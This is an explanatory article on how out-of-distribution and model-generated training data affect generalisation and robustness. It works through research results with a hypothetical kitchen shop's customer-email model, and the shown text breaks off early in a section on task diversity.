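# Training on out-of-distribution and model-generated data: effects on generalisation and robustness

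## What out-of-distribution, model-generated and robust mean, and how robustness is measured

A machine-learning model learns from examples and generally does best on inputs that resemble them. Developers often train models on data that differs from what the models will handle in use, either because they can't collect future inputs in advance or because they hope a broader mixture will make the model more robust. They also train models on text generated by other models, or by an earlier version of the same model, because it is cheap and they can generate as much as they want. The effect on a model depends on how much of this data is used and how far it is from the task, where "far" can mean two different things. Most of the research concerns language models. Image classifiers matter here mainly because researchers developed the standard measures of robustness on them.

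This section illustrates its terms with an imaginary online shop that sells kitchen appliances and wants a small language model to answer customers' emails. The shop has a general-purpose model that anyone can download, 20,000 old emails with the replies its staff sent, and access to a much larger model that could write more emails and replies. The case is realistic, since *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) mentions customer service as a setting where small models serve a dedicated group of users, whose requests may drift after the model is released.

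### Training distribution, target distribution and shift

The training distribution is the population of examples, with their frequencies, from which a model's training data comes. If one in ten of the shop's old emails concerns a warranty, and a rival's figure is one in fifty, their training distributions differ even if both get the same types of question.

The target distribution is the population of inputs on which the shop wants the model to work well. Here, that is next year's emails from all its customers, including people who have never written before. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data in use, such as one caused by a new product line or by opening in Portugal.

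*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) formalises the usual question of whether such data helps. A developer trains on n examples from the target distribution and m examples from another distribution, then measures error on the target distribution alone. By this measure, the m extra examples are worth having only if they reduce the target error.

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means unlikely under a reference distribution, which writers often leave unstated. The reference can be the target distribution, in which case OOD data is unlike what users usually send, or the model's own output distribution, in which case OOD data is text the model would rarely write given the same prompt.

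A text can be close to the target distribution but far from the model's own output, or the reverse. Suppose a customer asks about a refund and a hurried employee replies: "Rtn ok w/in 30d, lbl in acct, no box no refund." The exchange is typical of the target, but a general-purpose chat model would almost never write that reply. It would answer with two courteous paragraphs. A sonnet about autumn written by the model is typical of its output but far from the target, because customers don't ask for sonnets. The model's courteous answer to the refund question is close to both, but it may still state the wrong refund period, so neither kind of closeness guarantees that a text is correct.

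It can be hard to say what is out-of-distribution for a large model, because its pretraining covered so much. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model from scratch, character by character, only on children's stories written by GPT-4. These stories contain essentially no typing errors, so a misspelt word is unfamiliar to the model. The shop can't be equally sure of what is unfamiliar to the model it downloaded.

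### Where training text comes from, and how to measure its distance

Developers usually train language models in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large general collection of text. Developers then adapt it, commonly by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL), both of which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists among the standard methods. SFT trains the model to imitate a fixed set of example answers, such as the staff's replies. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and training makes those more likely. The shop might reward replies that cite the right clause of its returns policy.

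Distillation trains a student model on the outputs, or the output probabilities, of a teacher model. If the larger model answers the 20,000 emails and the small one learns to imitate the answers, the shop is distilling through SFT. Model-generated data, also called synthetic data, is a broader term for any training data that a model wrote wholly or partly, including the teacher's answers, customer emails that a model invented, and staff replies that a model tidied up.

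On-policy data consists of samples from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model's way of choosing outputs). Off-policy data comes from any other source, such as the shop's staff or the larger model. The distinction depends only on who or what produced the text, so off-policy text may still be familiar to the model. For example, a teacher from the same family of models may write much as the student does.

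Perplexity measures that strangeness, with lower values for more familiar text. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each successive token, then exponentiating the result. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing each time among four equally likely options.

Perplexity depends on the model, so it can be a poor measure of distance from the target. Seegmiller and Preum compared collections of real user prompts with several measures, including MAUVE, which scores the overlap of two bodies of text from 0 to 1. Random splits of the same prompts scored 0.96 on average, prompts from different periods scored 0.54, and prompts from different places scored about 0.05. The same collections were much closer to the random splits when measured by perplexity. Seegmiller and Preum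 suspect that extensive pretraining had made all of them easy for the model to predict.

KL divergence compares two whole distributions, P and Q, over the same set of outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose the staff approve half of all borderline refund requests and refuse half, while the untrained model would approve 90% and refuse 10%. If P is the staff's distribution and Q is the model's, the sum is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.294 + 0.805, or about 0.51. Two identical distributions would give zero. Swapping P and Q gives 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so the direction matters. The first calculation weights each outcome by how often the staff choose it, and the second by how often the model would produce it. Refusals, which are rare for the model, have a weight of 0.5 in the first calculation and dominate the total, but a weight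 of only 0.1 in the second.

### Tests of robustness

Robustness is how well performance holds up under a named shift, perturbation or attack. The change must be named because a model's accuracy can fall much more under one change than another, so no single figure describes its robustness. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), typing errors lowered one language model's accuracy on a task about price tags from 96% to 80%, while a change of currency format lowered it only to 91%. On another task, longer inputs lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

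The usual test scores a model on held-out examples from the training distribution. This measures how well the model would do on more of the shop's emails from last year. A held-out shifted test uses examples from elsewhere, such as a later month or customers who contributed nothing to the training data.

Seegmiller and Preum ran such tests on a large scale, using WildChat, a public collection of a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned three small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same period, user group or place as the test prompts. Models trained on older data lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models tested on a different user group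 lost 88% and won 2%, and those tested on a different place lost 88% and won 1%.

These losses are from head-to-head comparisons, so a model could lose nearly all of them while still writing acceptable answers. Losses were twice as high between user groups as between periods, even though the groups were slightly more alike by MAUVE. The test design may partly explain this. In the time tests, the oracle was trained on the earlier months as well as the latest one, so the two models' training data overlapped. In the user-group tests, heavy users tended to send one template repeatedly, so the training data for a group's oracle could have included near-copies of the test prompts. The shop can avoid this second problem by holding out whole customers and whole months instead of a random tenth of its emails.

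Other tests check whether a model relies on one suspected shortcut. In the shop's records, nearly every customer who wrote "unopened" got a refund, so a model could learn to answer yes whenever it sees that word, ignore the purchase date, and still score well on an ordinary test. To detect this, the shop writes test emails about unopened kettles bought two years ago. The best-known test of this type for language models is HANS, which detects models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites an experiment in which copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random seeds, scored alike on the ordinary test but very differently on HANS. A shortcut test can reveal only the fault it was designed to detect, so a model that scores well may still have others.

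Worst-case attacks go further. The evaluator searches among permitted alterations of an input for one that makes the model fail, and credits the model only if the search finds none. For the shop the permitted alterations might be anything a customer could add to an email to talk the model into an undeserved refund. The score describes the attacks that somebody tried, so a lazy search flatters the model. (Evaluators can also tamper with the answer, handing the model a flawed beginning and scoring whether it recovers.)

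Robustness on one type of test does not reliably carry over to another. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes such as blur, noise or pixel-level attacks predicted robustness to new, unaltered photographs at best only weakly.

### Effective robustness and accuracy on the line

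Comparing the robustness of two models is awkward even with a good shifted test. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model A that scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and a model B that scores 90% and 76%. B scores higher on the shifted test, but it is also better at the task generally and loses 14 points where A loses five, so it would be strange to call B more robust.

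Their solution is to ask what shifted accuracy one should have expected. They took 78 standard classifiers, all trained on the photograph collection ImageNet with no special effort at robustness, and plotted each one's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. The points fell close to a line, so ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

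effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is the fitted line, which is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A common choice is the logit, ln(x/(1−x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Suppose the baseline models follow the rule "shifted logit = ordinary logit − 0.5". An ordinary accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.386. Subtracting 0.5 and converting back gives a predicted shifted accuracy of 70.8%. The same steps turn 90% into 84.5%.

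| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 70.8% | +4.2 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 84.5% | −8.5 points |

Positive effective robustness is not enough to recommend a method. Some classifiers in the study had undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to make the model fail. On a test that took the worst of several near-identical video frames, they averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but their accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without adversarial training. Their effective robustness was positive because they did better on these frames than their low accuracy on standard data would predict. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness, and want a useful method to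 improve both.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to test how general the line is. Across 1,060 classifiers of small images, ordinary accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a re-collected test set, with both accuracies on a probit scale. For satellite photographs from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Longer training, more data of the same sort and different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it. One exception was tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, on which models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse after the shift.

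In Taori and colleagues' tests, training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only remedy that lifted models above the line on several natural shifts, though it did not always help. One classifier trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the line's prediction.

The measure can also mislead when the models being compared were trained on different data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with classifiers trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Whichever dataset supplied the ordinary test, the models trained on the other one looked more robust. This happens because a model does relatively badly on an ordinary test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts low accuracy for it on the shifted test,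 and the model exceeds that prediction. They corrected for this by predicting shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests at once, one for each source of training data. In a parallel comparison with small images, this cut the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models from 3.91 points to 0.56. The shop would have the same problem if it compared a model trained on staff replies with one trained on synthetic replies and used only staff-handled emails as its ordinary test.

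### How far the line holds for language models

For language models, the clearest evidence concerns loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct text a lower probability. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted loss on one dataset against loss on another for over 6,000 checkpoints, the saved states of models during training. The points followed smooth curves. Changing the model's size, changing the optimiser's settings or replacing the usual transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, barely moved a curve, but changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially. This fits the image results well. Two models with the same pretraining data and the same training loss should perform similarly on other datasets, and changing the pretraining data is the main way to change how a model performs on those datasets at a given training loss.

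But a model's loss can follow the curve even when its accuracy is no better than chance, as happened with one Mamba model in the study on a set of hard science questions.

Results for accuracy are less consistent. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence implies another, and scored them repeatedly on seven shifted tests. For each test, they predicted the score from ordinary accuracy and subtracted this prediction from the actual score, which gives a measure equivalent to effective robustness. They asked whether a model that scored above the prediction on one test tended to do so on the others. It did for some pairs of tests in some models, but the same pair could show the opposite relation in another model. The raw scores were just as uneven. An OPT model with 30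 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 128 examples, scored 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The study covers a single task and no model above 32 billion parameters, but within those limits it gives strong reason to distrust any claim of general robustness based on one shifted test.

Ordinary performance predicts robustness better when the shift is milder, such as a small change in wording. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) asked nine models questions from six datasets, using 24 versions of each question with changes such as paraphrases and stray characters. They counted how often all 24 answers agreed, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this consistency. They conclude that robustness may need less separate attention, since it arrives as models master a task. That goes too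 far as general advice, because their tests, as they acknowledge, leave out strong attacks and any change of meaning, and a model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as perfectly consistent. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. On one reading test, two models one point apart in accuracy were consistent on 78% and 56% of the questions.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 language models on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Substituting words without changing the meaning lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points, and rearranging the syntax lowered them by 1.64. Larger models lost more, which casts doubt on the idea that stronger models are more robust, although small models may have lost less because they were already scoring close to chance. Rankings change less than scores do, at least in *Brittlebench* (2026),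 where the order of models on altered questions correlated with the original order at between 0.67 and 0.97, depending on the alteration. Ordinary benchmarks are therefore more reliable for choosing between two models than for estimating how often the chosen model will fail.

### When a test stops measuring generalisation

All of these measures depend on the test containing something new to the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust only because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Developers remove copies of test questions from training data, usually by searching for matching strings of text, but this method misses reworded copies.

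Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common such copies are in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that would teach a model to solve a particular test question, however different the wording. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data, and found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of a set of competition programming problems. No standard filter, applied alone, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

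They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, which by the usual standard counts as generalisation to held-out questions. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. Fine-tuning on texts that only shared a topic with MuSR questions produced almost no gain.

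With a more realistic number of duplicates, four for each chosen question among 10,000 training examples, three models still scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean copies on the questions without duplicates. Four duplicates is realistic for any single question, but the duplicates of all 125 chosen questions together made up 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean copy got worse during training.

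I think these experiments, by their own standard, give strong evidence that training on near-copies inflates held-out scores, but weaker evidence that the gain is shallow.

The detective puzzles were so hard for Olmo 3 that it scored barely above guessing both before and after training. Its flat score is therefore weak evidence that nothing carried over. Training on semantic duplicates of the Python problems in MBPP did carry over to HumanEval, a different programming test, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

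Model-generated data makes the problem worse, because rephrasing existing material is one of the main uses of generating models. If the shop gives the larger model its test emails as style samples, the larger model will return thousands of near-copies, and training on them will raise the small model's test score regardless of what else it has learned. The same doubt applies to safety evaluation scores when developers train a model on scenarios that resemble the evaluations.

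The shop should set its test aside before anyone generates data and keep it out of every prompt to the generating model. It should also search the finished training set for text that matches the test in meaning or wording. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that evaluators also report a control test from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance, because a gain on the main test alone suggests shallow learning. They also recommend that evaluators prefer tests that are updated regularly.

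Spiesberger and colleagues take seriously the objection that none of this matters if developers manage to bring every common task inside the training distribution. The objection is strong for the shop, because the owner wants good replies to customers and has no reason to care whether the model reached them by deep or shallow generalisation. But then the test has to come from the customers too, and the best available test is the batch of emails that arrives after training.

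## How much data from outside the target distribution to add

Suppose the kitchen shop can buy 100,000 old customer emails, with replies, from a furniture retailer. These emails are far from the target distribution, because people who buy kettles rarely ask about moving furniture upstairs. One might expect that the shop should use all of the emails if they are similar enough to help, and none if they are too different.

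De Silva and colleagues found that adding a little data from an outside source can lower error on the target distribution, but adding a lot from the same source can raise it.

### Why a little can help and a lot can hurt

The simplest case is estimating an average. Say the shop wants to know how long its customers keep a product before returning it, and has n samples from them. It adds m samples from the furniture retailer, whose average differs by d, and pools everything. If individual samples have variance s² in both groups, the expected squared error of the pooled average is

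s²/(n+m) + (md/(n+m))²

The first term is the variance, or the error due to the luck of the draw. It shrinks with every extra sample, wherever the sample comes from. The second term is the squared bias. A fraction m/(n+m) of the data is off by d, so the pooled average is off by that fraction of d, which grows with the outside share. With n = 10, s² = 1 and d = 0.4, the numbers are:

| Outside samples (m) | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
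|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.018 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.071 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.132 | 0.141 |

The error is lowest when outside samples make up a share s²/(2nd²) of the total. Here that is 31%, or four to five samples. With 17 or more, the shop would do better using none. If d were only 0.2, the formula would give more than 100%, so every extra outside sample would help. Outside data helps mainly when target data is scarce. With 100 target samples instead of 10, and d back at 0.4, the best share drops to 3% and reduces the error by less than 2%.

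De Silva and colleagues proved that a classifier's error can also fall and then rise as outside data is added. Their classifier sorts numbers into two classes using a cut-off midway between the class averages, and the outside data consists of the same two classes shifted along the number line. The squared error of the cut-off follows the formula above, and the classifier's error rate falls and rises with it. But in one of their settings, with 100 target samples, their formula implies that adding 28 outside samples lowers the error rate only from 30.94% to 30.93%. Only experiments can show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

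### Experiments with image classifiers

De Silva and colleagues trained small image networks on a few target images, mostly 10 to 50 per class, and added increasing numbers of outside images. In one experiment, the networks learned to tell birds from cats in tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the outside images were birds and cats rotated by a fixed angle. When the rotation was slight, adding more images kept helping. At 60° and 135°, the error fell at first but had risen again by 20 rotated images per upright one. A smaller network did worse with 50 images rotated by 135° per upright image than with no rotated images. Similarly, slightly blurred images were harmless, but adding more heavily blurred images eventually made results worse.

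The same pattern appeared with rotated handwritten digits (MNIST) and in PACS and DomainNet, two collections that show the same kinds of object in different styles. In PACS, the target was photographs of dogs, elephants and horses, and sketches of the same animals helped in small numbers but hurt in large ones. In a harder DomainNet task with 40 kinds of animal, two of the three outside styles produced the same curve. Photographs of ships and trucks, which shared their two labels with the birds and cats, also produced it, even though they seem useless as training data for that task.

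In one exception, the target was CIFAR-10 and the outside images were shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. The error kept falling as more of these were added, though more slowly than with extra CIFAR-10 images. A shift this small behaves like the d = 0.2 case above.

The initial benefit of outside images shrank or disappeared as the number of target images grew, and after that outside images only did harm. By that reasoning, whether the furniture retailer's emails help depends on how much data the shop has for each kind of request. The shop has 20,000 emails of its own, so it has little to gain on common questions such as refunds. But it may have only a dozen emails about customs charges, and the furniture retailer's emails could help there.

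The usual precautions did not remove the harm. Random cropping and flipping reduced the error overall, as did pretraining on ImageNet pictures of birds and cats, but the error still rose as De Silva and colleagues added more images of ships and trucks. It rose even when they re-tuned the training settings for each amount of added data, using a validation set that contained only target images.

### Weighting examples by their source

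A developer who knows where each example came from can do better than pooling. In the estimation problem, the shop can average each group separately and combine the two averages using the weights that minimise the expected error. The error then falls from 0.078 with 5 outside samples to 0.068 with 20 and 0.063 with 100, whereas the pooled error rose to 0.141. At m = 100, the furniture retailer's average gets a weight of 37%, compared with 91% under pooling. The optimal weights depend on d, which the shop would have to estimate.

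For a neural network the equivalent is to minimise

α × (average loss on target examples) + (1 − α) × (average loss on outside examples)

and to choose α by trying several values. When De Silva and colleagues did this on PACS and CIFAR-10, the error no longer turned upwards. The best α was usually close to 1, which means that outside images had little influence. They take the fact that it never reached 1 as a sign that outside images always help at least slightly. That inference is weak, because their search left out the value 1 and so could never have selected it.

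Results also depend on the mix of images in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update. If outside images greatly outnumber target images, most batches contain few or no target images, and the updates from those batches are erratic. Filling half or three-quarters of every batch with target images reduced the error.

De Silva and colleagues call weighting a proof of concept because it needs source labels and a held-out target set for tuning α. The shop has these, but a developer working with text from the open web often lacks both.

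### Unrelated images with uninformative labels

Outside data can also be useful when it has nothing to do with the task. In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with added unrelated pictures, each given a uniform label, which assigns equal probability to every class. With ten classes, a picture of Homer Simpson is labelled 10% aeroplane, 10% frog and so on.

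They distinguish robust features from fragile ones. A robust feature, such as the outline of a wing, is strongly related to the class and survives small changes to the pixels. A fragile feature, such as a faint texture, is only weakly related to the class, but an image contains so many of them that a classifier can score well by adding them up. An attacker can shift them all at once with changes too small to see. Unrelated pictures share these fragile features with the target images but lack the robust ones. A classifier that relies on faint textures will therefore make a confident guess about a picture of Homer Simpson, and training with the uniform label penalises that confidence. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the weight on whatever features the picture contains, which are mostly fragile.

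Lee and colleagues worked this out for a simple linear classifier trained on attacked images. The gradient that shrinks each fragile weight is about (η + λ)/2, where η is how strongly the fragile features point towards one class and λ is the strength of the attack. The gradient on the robust weight is about λ/2 once that weight is positive, so it shrinks too, but more slowly than the fragile weights. Training therefore needs enough target images to build the robust weight back up, and too much emphasis on unrelated images would do damage.

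In the experiments, half of every batch consisted of unrelated pictures. Adding the method to a standard form of adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks, from 48.3% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.3% to 53.8% on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about 0.9 points in both cases. The CIFAR-10 gain was much larger against one common single attack, from 49.9% to 56.8%, but the AutoAttack result is the better guide because a real attacker can choose the attack. Giving the unrelated pictures more influence increased robustness to that single attack but reduced robustness to another.

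The method also helped with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, mostly when labelled images were scarce:

| Unrelated pictures added | Accuracy with 2,500 training images | Accuracy with the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 94.5% |
| House numbers | 68.6% | 94.5% |
| Characters from *The Simpsons* | 70.1% | 94.4% |
| Varied small photographs | 72.5% | 95.2% |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which collection of outside data will help. With 100 low-resolution training images from ten ImageNet classes, adding photographs of places raised accuracy from 37.9% to 41.8%, while adding pictures of objects without backgrounds lowered it to 36.2%. The method also needs a fixed list of classes, so the shop could use it for a filter that sorts emails by topic, but not directly for writing replies.

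Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018, had already used uniform labels. The method trains a classifier on unrelated examples so that it stops making confident predictions about inputs that belong to none of its classes. The aim was to detect such inputs, and Lee and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind treated better classification as a side effect.

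### Altering the training text of language models

A developer without outside text can make some by altering the text they have. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) insert synonyms of some words at random places in a passage and train a model to predict the true next word from the altered passage. They trained three small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, on a modest set of Wikipedia articles and tested them on other kinds of writing. For GPT-2, the MAUVE score, which measures similarity to human text, rose from 0.47 to 0.57 on web pages and from 0.10 to 0.17 on stories.

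The method behind these gains alters the training text and also inserts synonyms into the passage when the model is in use. When Cen, Zhu and colleagues altered only the training text, GPT-2 did no better on web pages than after ordinary training. This test therefore gives developers no evidence that adding altered text to a training set helps by itself.

They prove less than the title suggests. They show that a suitable perturbation makes a family of models "extrapolable", which means that any two models in the family that agree on all the training text also agree on unfamiliar text, though both may be wrong about it. The strongest version of the theorem also requires the perturbation to make each unfamiliar passage indistinguishable from some familiar one, and inserting a few synonyms is unlikely to do that.

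A follow-up paper, *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), replaced synonyms with small changes to the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model. A second network learns which changes to make. This lowered perplexity on every test for all three models tried, OPT, Qwen3 and GPT-Neo. OPT's perplexity fell from 226 to 104 on web pages and from 604 to 235 on German text. The older synonym method, run for comparison, raised perplexity in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test.

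Much of the improvement may come from noise of any kind. For GPT-Neo, an existing method that adds random noise to the word vectors reached 68 on web pages, against 66 for the learned changes, and did slightly better on computer code. The learned changes also lowered OPT's MAUVE score from 0.77 to 0.62 on Wikipedia text like the training data, so the text it generated resembled Wikipedia less even though it predicted Wikipedia text better. The shop should check for the same trade-off before it accepts a gain on unfamiliar emails.

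### Choosing text by how much a model learns from it

Developers who don't know a model's eventual task may still want to measure how much it can learn from different outside texts. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They estimate it from the training curve by taking the loss on each token when the token first appears in training, subtracting the finished model's loss on it, and adding up the differences. If four successive losses are 6, 5, 4 and 3 and the finished model's loss is always 3, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. Random noise scores near zero because the loss never falls, while repetitive text scores low because the loss falls almost at once and there is nothing left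 to learn.

Su and colleagues tested whether epiplexity predicts how useful a data source is by training a separate model with 124 million parameters on each of five large sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' average accuracy on seven general tests, which is suggestive at most because there were only five data points.

They then built a selector that keeps forecasting, during training, which source will add the most epiplexity and draws more text from it. They compared it with sampling in proportion to each source's size and with ADO, an earlier selector. Each model trained on 15 billion tokens, and the figures are averages over ten tests and three runs:

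| Model size | Proportional sampling | ADO | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The advantage over ADO is negligible for the small model and half a point for the larger one. Researchers often use The Pile to compare data selectors. Su and colleagues also report that a model trained only on its largest source, ordinary web pages, beat one trained with ADO. Choosing one good source can matter more than carefully mixing several, although task diversity also has an effect.

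The same measure can guide a model that writes training text. Su and colleagues started with two copies of GPT-2, a generator and a learner, and rewarded the generator when training on its latest text lowered the learner's loss on everything the generator had written so far. When the reward used only the loss on the latest batch, the generator drifted towards noise. When the reward favoured predictable text, 47% of the four-word sequences in the output were repeats, compared with 3% in real text.

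After this training, the learner's average on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 73.9 to 76.7. Training on text from an ordinary GPT-2 that received no reward raised it to 76.0, so epiplexity accounts for 0.7 of the 2.8 points. Most of the total gain came from a single test of grammatical judgement, on which the starting model's score varied widely between runs. The learner's perplexity on real web text worsened from 24.7 to 27.4. This is weak evidence that epiplexity improves generated data. The selection results are somewhat stronger, but no model in the study had more than 1.3 billion parameters.

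### How much incorrect text a language model tolerates

Text with random errors is close to an extreme case of data from outside the target distribution. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text. They replaced some of the tokens the models had to predict with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, but left the input text clean. When half of the tokens to be predicted were random, the average loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

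Peng and Jin call this increase in loss modest, although it doubles the perplexity from about 18 to 36. A model that had learned the corrupted data perfectly would give half its probability to random tokens and half to its usual predictions. Halving the probability of the right token raises the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, which is close to the observed rise of 0.72. So the model seems to have learned the language almost as well as before, while also learning that half of the tokens it had to predict would be random. If text were sampled from it directly, about half the tokens would be nonsense, but always taking the most probable token would avoid most of the damage.

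Peng and Jin explain the tolerance by measuring gradients, the directions in which individual examples push the model's weights. Gradients from correct examples pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical directions. Gradients from corrupted examples had close to zero similarity with any other gradients, so they largely cancelled out in large enough batches. Relying on this cancellation takes a lot of compute. At 50% corruption, training was unstable until Peng and Jin made the batches twelve times larger, and they doubled the total training so that the model still saw as much correct text as before.

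Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Peng and Jin found that an image classifier's accuracy collapsed under consistent mislabelling but not under random mislabelling. In terms of the estimation example, random errors mostly add variance, which more data can average out, while consistent errors add bias, which more data from the same source cannot remove. The furniture retailer's emails contain both kinds. Typing mistakes are fairly harmless, but if every reply gives a 14-day return period when the shop allows 30 days, each extra email pushes the model further towards the wrong answer.

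### Finding the right amount

The best amount of outside data depends on the size of the shift and on how much target data there is, so the shop has to find it by trial rather than copy a percentage from these results. It should first record the source of every example and correct the differences it already knows about, such as the return period. It can then train the same model several times on all of its own emails plus 0, 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 furniture emails. Wide steps are best at first, since the share of outside data is what matters, and the shop can try finer steps around the best result.

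Each run should make the same number of passes over the shop's own emails. Otherwise, adding furniture emails also means training less on the shop's own, and the shop can't tell which change affected the results. With the number of passes fixed, adding more furniture emails makes training longer, which can improve a model by itself. Peng and Jin say this is why one of their classifiers scored slightly higher after training with as many wrong labels as right ones. The shop therefore needs one more run, with no furniture emails but as many training steps as the longest of the others.

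The validation set, held out by customer and month as before, must contain only emails from the shop's own customers. If it also contains furniture emails, the score can keep improving while replies to kitchen customers get worse. The differences between amounts of added data may be small. With 1,000 validation emails and 90% of replies correct, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about one percentage point, so the shop should repeat each run with several random seeds and ignore a dip that appears with only one seed. If two amounts perform equally well, the smaller one is cheaper and carries less risk of bias.

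The clearest sign of too much outside data is that error on the target validation set rises while the loss on furniture emails keeps falling. Another is mistakes that carry over from the source data, such as offering assembly services that the shop doesn't provide. An average can hide both signs, so the shop should also score each topic separately. If replies about customs charges improve while replies about refunds get worse, the shop can keep only the furniture emails about customs, or give all the furniture emails less weight.

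The shop should repeat the exercise as it collects more of its own emails, because an amount of outside data that helped when it had 500 emails may hurt once it has 50,000.

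## Why broad training can produce general solutions

So far, outside data has served as extra, slightly biased examples of a single task. Data from many different tasks can also change the kind of solution a model learns. A model trained on a few tasks can do well by storing a separate procedure for each, but one trained on many may learn a single method that also works on tasks absent from training. In this section, "out-of-distribution" and "unseen" mean far from the training tasks, whether or not the text resembles the model's own output.

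Suppose the shop's training emails cover refunds, warranties and deliveries. A model could learn a separate procedure for each topic and a way to tell which one applies. Or it could learn to find the relevant clause in whatever policy text accompanies the email, and apply it. Both models would score well on a test covering the same three topics, but only the second could handle emails about a new trade-in scheme.

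### Regression with a limited number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this change on a problem simple enough for them to calculate the best possible answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients, w. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y = w·x plus noise. A small transformer has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The transformer's weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so it has to infer the task from the examples, an ability called in-context learning.

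Before training, they drew a fixed set of M tasks. Every training sequence used one of these tasks with fresh numbers and noise. They then tested the transformer on newly drawn tasks and compared its predictions with those of two estimators.

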